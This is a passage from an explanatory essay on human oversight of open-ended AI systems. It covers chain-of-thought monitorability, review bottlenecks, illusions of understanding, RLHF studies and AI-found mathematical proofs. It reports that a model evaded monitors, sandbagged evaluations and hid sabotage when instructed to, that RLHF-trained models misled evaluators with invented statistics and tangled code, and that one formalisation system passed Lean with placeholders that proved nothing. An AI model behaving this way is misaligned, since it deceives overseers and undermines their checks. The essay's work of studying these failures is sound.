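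*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses these qualities to measure what a model loses when training shortens its reasoning. A language model assigned a single score from 0 to 4 that combined them. On difficult science questions, the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps of this training.

They then trained the shortened model to write more informative reasoning. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. It is rewarded for an answer that is more probable after its own chain of thought than on average across all the chains. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after three others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is positive. If the probability is 0.9 after all four, the reasoning gives no information about the answer, and the reward is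 zero. A further term penalises the model for changing which answers follow a given text, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

| Test questions | Share of the lost score recovered | Share of the shortening kept |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science | 56% | 80% |
| Broad exam | 42% | 82% |
| Mathematics competition | 24% | 73% |

The model answered the exam and competition questions at least as accurately as before, so the main drawback was somewhat longer reasoning. Recovery was poorest in competition mathematics, and the model had trained only on science questions, so the method may work less well on the unfamiliar tasks that an open-ended system reaches.

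Changes to a model's architecture could make readable reasoning much less efficient by comparison. A *looped Transformer* passes information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so part of its reasoning never becomes words. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found such networks can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If so, developers who insist on ordinary networks would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

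OpenAI used the technique in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and several colleagues said they had limited the technique's use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Some experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and going further.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and says that keeping reasoning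 monitorable is a core goal of its research. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report, which found the decline at most lengths of output, so shorter reasoning alone can't explain it.

The overview doesn't attribute the decline to looping, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Astra is both more capable than Sol and harder to monitor, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show whether making Astra more readable would have made it less capable.

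### The time people need

The requirement can also slow a system down, even if it never excludes the system's best artifact. Suppose the system takes 9 hours to design a new enzyme and an expert takes 1 hour to understand the result, so each enzyme takes 10 hours. If the system becomes ten times as fast, each enzyme takes 1.9 hours, so the whole process is only about five times as fast. However fast the system gets, the process can't become more than ten times as fast, because the expert still needs an hour.

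More experts help if the artifacts are independent, since the experts can study them at the same time. Adding experts helps much less if each artifact builds on the last. A chain of 100 artifacts, each needing a day of study before the system may use it, takes at least 100 days regardless of the number of experts or the amount of computing power.

Even simple checking takes considerable time. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements of solutions to grade-school problems, which at up to 45 seconds each took as much as 200 hours. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins. Reviewing each one for 45 seconds would have taken a person 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

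A computer scored every program, so people had to read only a few of the best. How much human review slows a search therefore depends on when it happens. Reviewing only the finished results slows the search little, provided the automatic score is reliable and the intermediate programs can do no harm. If the strong form of the requirement applies to every artifact the system builds on, the search can go only as fast as people can review those artifacts.

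Sheth and colleagues suggest a compromise in which monitors that use little computing power screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. If a system produces 1,000 artifacts a day and the monitors pass on 5% of them, people have 50 to study. This could catch known kinds of danger, but it wouldn't help people learn from the other 950. OpenAI also reports that monitoring all of Astra's external tool use takes significant computing power.

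These calculations show that human review can limit a system's speed, but they don't measure how often it does. Sheth and colleagues say that scale and the difficulty of judging complex artifacts limit human oversight, but they give no figures for how long it takes. A useful experiment would run the same open-ended system with and without a pause for human study, and compare what each version found after a month.

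### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues claim more broadly that open-ended systems face a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. Speed is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is whether the system respects its constraints and avoids harm. They hold that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They describe the trade-off as structural but offer no proof.

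Suppose five reviewers have 40 working hours a day between them, and the system may release only what they have studied. If a routine artifact takes 2 hours to review and a highly novel one takes 4, the system can release 20 routine artifacts a day or 10 novel ones. Releasing 20 novel ones would take 80 hours of review, so half would go out unexamined. The system therefore has to give up some novelty or some speed. A complexity budget limits novelty, and a longer wait for review limits speed.

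The conflict between speed, novelty and safety depends on how much review time is available and how long each artifact takes to review, and both can change. If good explanations cut the review time for a novel artifact from 4 hours to 2, the same reviewers could study 20 a day, and the system would gain speed and novelty with no loss of safety. Five more reviewers would have the same effect. It is therefore plausible that nobody can maximise all three at once with a fixed amount of oversight. The stronger claim, that improving two always harms the third, holds only for a system that already makes the best possible use of its reviewers.

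It also fails for systems whose output can do little harm. Sheth and colleagues accept that art and games can tolerate more exploration than drug discovery or robotics, and want developers to state openly the balance they have chosen.

OpenAI reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. If these results are right and Astra is also harder to monitor, safety improved in one respect and worsened in another. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning might receive fewer flags for the same behaviour, so the fall in flags may overstate the improvement.

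Sheth and colleagues cite the rapid growth of the OpenClaw agent software as evidence for the trade-off. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. If the skills arrived over those 60 days, about 90 were added each day. Six full-time reviewers could have checked them all at half an hour each, but a full day's audit of each would have taken about 90 people. These figures show that the registry grew faster than anyone secured it, but they don't show whether careful review at that speed was impossible or only expensive.

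## When artifacts seem clear but are not understood

Asking people whether they understood an artifact takes seconds, while testing them can take hours, so developers who are short of reviewers may be tempted to approve whatever people rate as clear. Such ratings measure *perceived understandability*, which is how well people feel they understand something. This can differ greatly from how well they actually understand it, and an open-ended system that produces many artifacts, or learns from the ratings, will tend to widen the gap.

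### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand familiar things. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

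People rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it. For instance, someone might start with a 5 for the zipper because they know that the slider joins two rows of teeth, then drop to a 3 when they try to write down why the teeth stay joined after the slider has passed and get stuck. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense because people notice at once if they can't recall a capital city, whereas a mechanism has many layers and knowing the top one can feel like knowing them all.

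*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. People may also overestimate their understanding because they don't distinguish their own knowledge from other people's. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, cites an experiment in which people who read about made-up phenomena claimed to understand them better if the text said that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to access. If people don't make this distinction, telling reviewers that a system can explain its design might raise their ratings of the design.

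Regression to the mean could also lower the average rating, but probably only if researchers asked again just about items that people had rated highly. People who give an extreme rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time, which would raise low ratings as well as reduce high ones.

A more serious complication is that trying to explain one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. Meyers et al. (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works then claimed to know less about how snow forms. According to Wilson, people who only copied out an explanation also lowered their ratings, though by less. The first ratings may still have been too high, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of how badly someone misunderstood a particular item.

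### Scientists and machine-made findings

Scientific training may not remove the illusion. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools could make the problem worse. They describe three illusions:

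- *Explanatory depth.* A scientist uses an AI model that predicts some phenomenon with 97% accuracy and believes that she understands the phenomenon, although the model may work quite differently from the process that produced the data.
- *Exploratory breadth.* Scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
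- *Objectivity.* Scientists believe that a tool has no point of view or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

The illusion of exploratory breadth matters especially for open-ended systems, because it can arise even if people fully understand every artifact. Suppose a system designs 500 batteries, all variations on one chemistry, and engineers can explain each one. They may conclude that they know what good batteries look like, although the system never tried other chemistries. Tests on single artifacts can't reveal this, so someone would have to look at the whole series and ask what is missing.

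Messeri and Crockett also explain why machine-made findings may feel especially clear. In experiments, people prefer explanations that are simple, broad and quantitative, and that reduce a phenomenon to more basic parts. AI tools often seem to offer these qualities, but how well people feel they understand something doesn't always match how well they do. Most of this evidence comes from experiments on the general public and students, and is applied to working scientists largely by analogy.

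In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) points out that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and argues that scientists who treat explanations as provisional will be aware of their limits. This awareness matters for the human-learnability requirement. Reviewers who understand 60% of a design can order more tests or limit where people use it if they know which 40% they are missing, but they will do neither if they believe they understand all of it.

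### Tests of explanations from AI systems

Several recent studies have both asked people how well they understood an AI system and tested their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who turn to chatbots for advice, describes an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

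Explanations can also make people worse at noticing mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct. Those who saw the reasoning the model wrote before answering found it helpful in only 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure for any kind of explanation. Participants got the most help in understanding how the AI reached its answer from a justification that a model wrote afterwards, independently of that reasoning. People accepted more wrong answers when the explanations were more convincing.

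When people found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and they were usually right to. But most answers with such explanations were wrong, so someone who rejected all of them without reading them would also have been right most of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that unhelpful explanations improve people's judgement.

Studies that collect only ratings can't detect any of these problems. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), language models wrote explanations of seven kinds of charts that show what influenced an AI system's output. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26 points. Trust rose because people felt they understood more, and people with less experience with these charts gained more. These may be real improvements, but explanations that only sounded good could produce the same ratings,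 and beginners are probably the least able to tell the difference.

### What happens when a system selects for high ratings

Even a rating that usually reflects understanding becomes less reliable once a system uses it to choose among many artifacts. Suppose that the rating S of an artifact is the sum of how well people understand it, U, and how persuasive it is for other reasons, P, such as its confident tone or attractive diagrams. Measure each from its average, and let U have a variance of 1 and P a variance of 3. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, then

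E[U | S = s] = s × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(P)) = s/4.

An artifact that scores 4 points above average is therefore expected to be only 1 point above average in understanding, with the other 3 coming from persuasiveness. Individual artifacts vary around this expectation, so about one in eight with this score is harder to understand than the average artifact.

The table shows what happens if a system produces many artifacts and keeps only the highest-rated one. The last column shows the result of choosing with a perfect test of understanding.

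| Artifacts produced | Rating of the winner | Its understanding | Its persuasiveness | Understanding if a perfect test chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Understanding still increases as the system produces more artifacts, but persuasiveness increases three times as fast. Asking more people for ratings wouldn't help much. Averaging 100 ratings smooths out differences between readers, but a confident tone that impresses nearly everyone raises the average as much as it raises a single rating.

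The result depends on both assumptions. Independence fails if the explanations that teach people most are also less persuasive, perhaps because they mention doubts and exceptions. If c is the covariance between U and P, the expected understanding becomes

E[U | S = s] = s × (1 + c) / (4 + 2c).

When c is −1, a correlation of about −0.58, the expected understanding is zero whatever the rating, so a high rating gives no information about understanding. If the correlation is more negative, people understand the top-rated artifacts less than average ones. A positive correlation helps only a little. At a correlation of 0.5, an artifact rated 4 above average is about 1.3 above average in understanding.

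The assumption of normal distributions matters more for extreme scores. Suppose that one artifact in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its rating without helping anyone understand it. Without such tricks, an artifact with a rating of 10 would be 2.5 above average in understanding. With them, more than 99% of the artifacts with that rating contain the trick, and people understand them about as well as they understand an average artifact. Searching harder then finds more artifacts with the trick, but not artifacts that people understand better.

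Training on the ratings can do more damage than selection, because it changes what the system produces. Suppose that, for the same effort, a system can raise its rating by 1 point by making an artifact easier to understand, or by 2 points by making it sound more authoritative. Training will then favour the authoritative tone. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target.

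### Language models trained on human approval

The best-known experiment on this effect comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a standard way of training chatbots. People judge a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and the first model is trained to earn high scores from it. The experiment compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

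In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that learned from ordinary users' preferences on the website Chatbot Arena. Then 35 experienced readers had up to three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model earned reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Ten students with programming experience could run each program and had up to ten minutes to judge it.

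Training barely improved the models' accuracy but made people approve their outputs more often. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | People's judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
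| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

The trained models learned to make their mistakes harder to find. On the reading task, they invented statistics, quoted misleading parts of the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that evaluators couldn't follow, so evaluators relied on running their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. A wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear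 structure let the evaluator find the mistake easily.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it did with the flawed reward. This supports their view that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. On the reading task, the reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right, not for being correct. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer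 from that part. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

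The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain models on this task.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that popular training software often cuts texts off, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice.

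The critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF, at least for the one set-up that Chandna and colleagues retrained, so the original study shouldn't count as evidence that standard training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about what happens when a model trains against a judge who can't check the answer. Overseers would be in that position if an open-ended system's artifacts became too difficult for them. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so its finding that such a model can also mislead real readers still stands. Those readers had the passage but only three minutes to answer, and the passage averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 15 minutes of reading.

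Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from user feedback. But their own result suggests that giving a judge the information needed to check an answer can outweigh that incentive.

### Testing use and memory

One alternative to ratings is to have people use an idea on new cases, as Schut and colleagues did with their grandmasters. This reveals who can only recognise an explanation they have seen before. People can still pass by luck. Suppose each artifact comes with ten yes-or-no questions and people need eight right answers to pass. Someone who guesses will pass 5.5% of the time, so if one person took the test for each of 1,000 artifacts that nobody understood, about 55 of the artifacts would appear to be understood. A longer test reduces the effect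 of luck, though not of persuasiveness. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, only about 6 would appear to be understood.

In the selection example with 1,000 artifacts, replacing the rating, whose error has a variance of 3, with a test whose error has a variance of 0.25 would raise people's understanding of the winning artifact from 1.6 to 2.9. A perfect test would raise it to 3.2.

The main drawback is that somebody must write the questions and know the answers, which is difficult if the artifact is a new discovery. Heck recommends *preregistration*, in which researchers write down their predictions before they collect data. Reviewers could do the same, for example by predicting how a new enzyme will behave at 60°C and then measuring it. The experiment provides the right answer, so no examiner has to understand the enzyme first. This requires artifacts with consequences people can observe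 quickly, and an experiment for each prediction.

A delayed test also catches understanding that fades. For example, people might get 80% of the questions right just after reading an explanation and 50% a week later, while people who never read it get 45%. The explanation's effect after a week is then only 5 percentage points. But the wait slows the system, especially when each artifact builds on the last. A delayed test also can't distinguish people who never understood an idea from people who understood it and forgot it, unless they also took a test right after reading.

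*RLHS* (2025) proposes a training method called *hindsight simulation*, in which a judge sees a simulation of the consequences of a model's output before giving feedback on it. If the simulation is accurate, a persuasive but harmful recommendation should lose its appeal.

### Planted errors and explaining back

Examiners can also plant errors in some copies of an artifact and see whether reviewers find them. This catches reviewers who agree with whatever they read. It also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors and 3 real ones, they have probably found about 60% of the real ones too, so there may be 2 more that nobody has noticed. Some copies must have no planted errors, or reviewers could score well by objecting to everything.

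The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Wen and colleagues' results make this doubtful for a system trained on human approval. Their evaluators often looked first for code that might read beyond the end of a list, and the trained model had become less likely to make that mistake. An examiner who planted such errors would get reassuring results while the real errors went unnoticed. Planting good errors also requires someone who knows the artifact well, and the examiner must keep careful records so that nobody releases an altered copy.

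Rozenblit and Keil's experiments suggest asking people to explain an artifact in their own words. This can show them gaps in their understanding that they hadn't noticed, and Wilson found that the lower self-ratings partly persisted a week later. However, the zipper and snow result means that examiners shouldn't rely on how much confidence people lose. They need to score the explanation itself for accuracy and missing steps, which takes an expert's time as well as the reviewer's.

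People also have to explain without AI help. Otherwise, the explanation may show only what the AI system can write. Messeri and Crockett cite research in which students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming task so that evaluators couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.

### Training the judge against persuasion

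Human and automated judges can also practise on artifacts that are persuasive but wrong. The sneaky prover in prover-verifier training supplies such examples automatically. In the selection example, if practice reduced the variance of persuasiveness from 3 to 1, an artifact scoring 4 above the average would be 2 above it in understanding instead of 1. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit from a related method, debate, for models that learn from the judgements of other AI systems. The models argue against each other, so each has a reason to point out the other's misleading claims.

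This kind of training requires examples that someone has reliably labelled as right or wrong, such as school mathematics problems, and nobody has such labels for a new theory. The training also mainly catches tricks like those in the examples. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to tell whether its output is flawed. The detector scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models, which nobody had instructed to mislead.

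Practice has limits for human judges too. Wen and colleagues gave 45 readers ten practice questions and kept the 35 who did not blindly agree with the model. These readers still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

### Keeping the test out of training

If a system trains on the results of any of these tests, it can learn to raise scores without improving understanding, as Macina and colleagues' tutor did by giving away solutions. Developers can reduce this risk by using the tests only as audits. They could approve artifacts by a method that takes little effort, then test people on a random sample of the approved ones and never use the results as a reward. If people pass the test on all 60 artifacts in a sample, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the approved artifacts would fail. Running 60 tests is practical even for a system that produces 1,000 artifacts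 a day, though perhaps not every day.

The audit also loses value with repeated use. If developers keep changing the system until it passes, the version they release may have passed by luck. They would need new questions for each version and a record of how many versions failed before the one they released.

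## Machine proofs that are verified before they are understood

Software can check a mathematical proof, so overseers don't have to rely on how clear it seems. Lean, a leading proof assistant, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results it relies on. This check covers only the exact formal statement proved, so people still have to judge whether the statement matches the problem they had in mind, whether the result is new and whether it matters, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*.

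In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In some cases, the proof assistant Lean accepted the proof before anyone could explain it. In another case, mathematicians understood the proof quickly, but Lean could not yet check all of it.

### Erdős problem 728

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, now collected on a website. In early January 2026, Kevin Barreto used two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, to solve number 728. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own. The final output was a Lean proof. Sothanaphan rewrote it as ordinary mathematics, doing by hand what a trained translator model would do. The current version of the rewrite is dated 27 January.

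The problem is about factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The question is how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a and b are both kept well below n to rule out trivial examples. The proof shows that the excess can be roughly any chosen multiple of log n.

The main idea involves carrying digits in addition. The proof turns the problem into one about the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. Ernst Kummer proved that a prime p divides this number as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. If m is 3, the number is 20, or 2 × 2 × 5. The number 3 is written 11 in base 2, and adding 11 to 11 produces two carries, one for each factor of 2. Adding 3 to 3 in base 5 produces one carry, for the factor of 5. In base 3 there are no carries, and 3 does not divide 20.

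The proof needs an m that produces many carries in the base of every small prime, while none of the next few numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Sothanaphan calls such an m "carry-rich but spike-free". The proof shows that one exists, without constructing it, by counting the numbers between M and 2M that fail either condition. If M is large, there are too few of them to fill the range.

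Other mathematicians could use this idea almost immediately. Terence Tao noticed that the argument allows a much larger excess than the theorem claims. Carl Pomerance extended his own earlier work to get similar results, and modified versions of the argument solved Erdős problems 729 and 401. It helped that Erdős and Pomerance had used similar methods, so number theorists already knew the concepts. Several people also helped rewrite the proof, for example by running Aristotle again to simplify it and by searching the literature.

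*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (March 2026) describes a verified proof that differed from the one the researchers thought they had. They took a draft proof from ChatGPT and had Aristotle formalise all the results in Lean. They later noticed that one step of the draft was wrong. Confused that Lean had accepted the proof, they translated the formal version back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. The theorem was true all along, but until then they had misunderstood why.

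*LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on automatic formalisation, argues that formal proofs should be used to guarantee the correctness of any argument an AI system discovers. It cites a Google DeepMind study of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems, of which only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". Lean would reject any solution with a faulty step, but it would accept a valid proof of a misread problem.

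### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any fixed ε > 0 it is less than n<sup>1+ε</sup> once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture, as Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding*. The model found arrangements with at least n<sup>1+ε</sup> such pairs for one fixed ε > 0.

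The same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a shorter proof and their own reflections. The proof gives an ε of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, many pairs of points are √65 apart because 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A point far from the edge has 16 others at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances equal to 1. To get more pairs, Erdős used numbers with more prime factors of a suitable kind, which can be written as sums of two squares in more ways.

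The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It used *number fields*, which extend the ordinary fractions with roots such as √5, and let them grow without limit. It then projected points from the resulting high-dimensional grids onto the plane. The argument works only if the root discriminant, a measure of each field's complexity, stays bounded as the fields grow. An existing theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides such fields.

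People checked this proof by reading it. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, and he writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Will Sawin then simplified it by showing that a single prime was enough where the model had used many. Victor Wang says checking went relatively smoothly because the full argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

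Formalisation in Lean was slower in this case. Park describes one team whose automated system failed to formalise the disproof because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. The system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's check but proved nothing. Another team finished a formal proof, but only by assuming the two deepest results it relied on.

The mathematicians differ over how much the disproof taught them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, thinks it shows that number theory has more to offer this part of geometry than people suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Sawin explains why the idea was easy to miss. In the most natural generalisation of Erdős's grid, the estimate is the same for every number field, so there seemed to be no reason to try a sequence of them.

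Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints to reconstruct the proof and then takes time t. The difficulty is roughly 2<sup>k</sup> + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2<sup>k</sup> possible sequences of hints. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample and then to try a sequence of ever larger number fields. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints is fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's proof about a related distance problem would have needed a longer one. He offers this as speculation, but a similar measure could estimate how hard a machine's proof would be for a given group of experts to learn.

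### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it can, and published a written proof and a Lean version with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model formalised it in 17 more, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

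The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that Clay's formulation allows a solution of this kind, but that the versions without a force remained open.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that mathematicians had some confidence in the proof because Lean accepted it. But shortly after the announcement, Gamburd wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages, and the formal version has 616,000 lines.

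Human understanding of the proof has come in stages. Before the end of September, Lei and Ren published *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), a readable account of the first part of the proof, for which they claim no original contribution. They also added a simpler model that explains the innermost part of the flow more clearly. The companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), followed in November. The two papers took about two months to appear, while the machines took 105 hours to find and formalise the proof.

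The main idea is to start with a swirling flow that shrinks towards a point while almost keeping its shape. This flow does not satisfy the equations exactly. One part of the error fades so quickly before the breakdown that a smooth force can account for it, and the proof cancels the rest by adding rapidly oscillating pulses.

A related proof shows that a result found with AI's help can still be easy to explain. In August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

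People have not verified OpenAI's proof with the same confidence as a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to a BBC report relayed in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. Alpöge and Buckmaster have since claimed to prove the version without an outside force, in a 79-page paper of 20 November. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

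### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. The Next Web reported that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned the rest might contain errors. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) says the claims include work on four of the Millennium problems and thinks many of the results are correct.

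Even if all of them are, people will take a long time to learn from them. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need almost 14 years. If each one required nine experts, as the companion paper on unit distances did, the release would create 6,498 expert assignments.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof he developed with Anthropic's Claude. Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, that the work took about six weeks. The Lean version of the proof has about 17 million lines. Looking at each line for one second would take a person working 40 hours a week more than two years. FunSearch's programs, by contrast, were short enough to read in full.

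Specialists certified the proof a day later. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the proof establishes the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Separate programs then checked the proof itself.

Nobody yet fully understands the proof, including Alpöge. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, but Claude supplied key steps. Hindustan Times reports that he said he was not yet an expert in those steps and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, expects the proof to take time to understand.

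As of December, the institute had not decided whether to award its prize, because it wrote the rules before such systems existed. Those rules require publication in a refereed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Port.

### How machine proofs of Euclid differ from human ones

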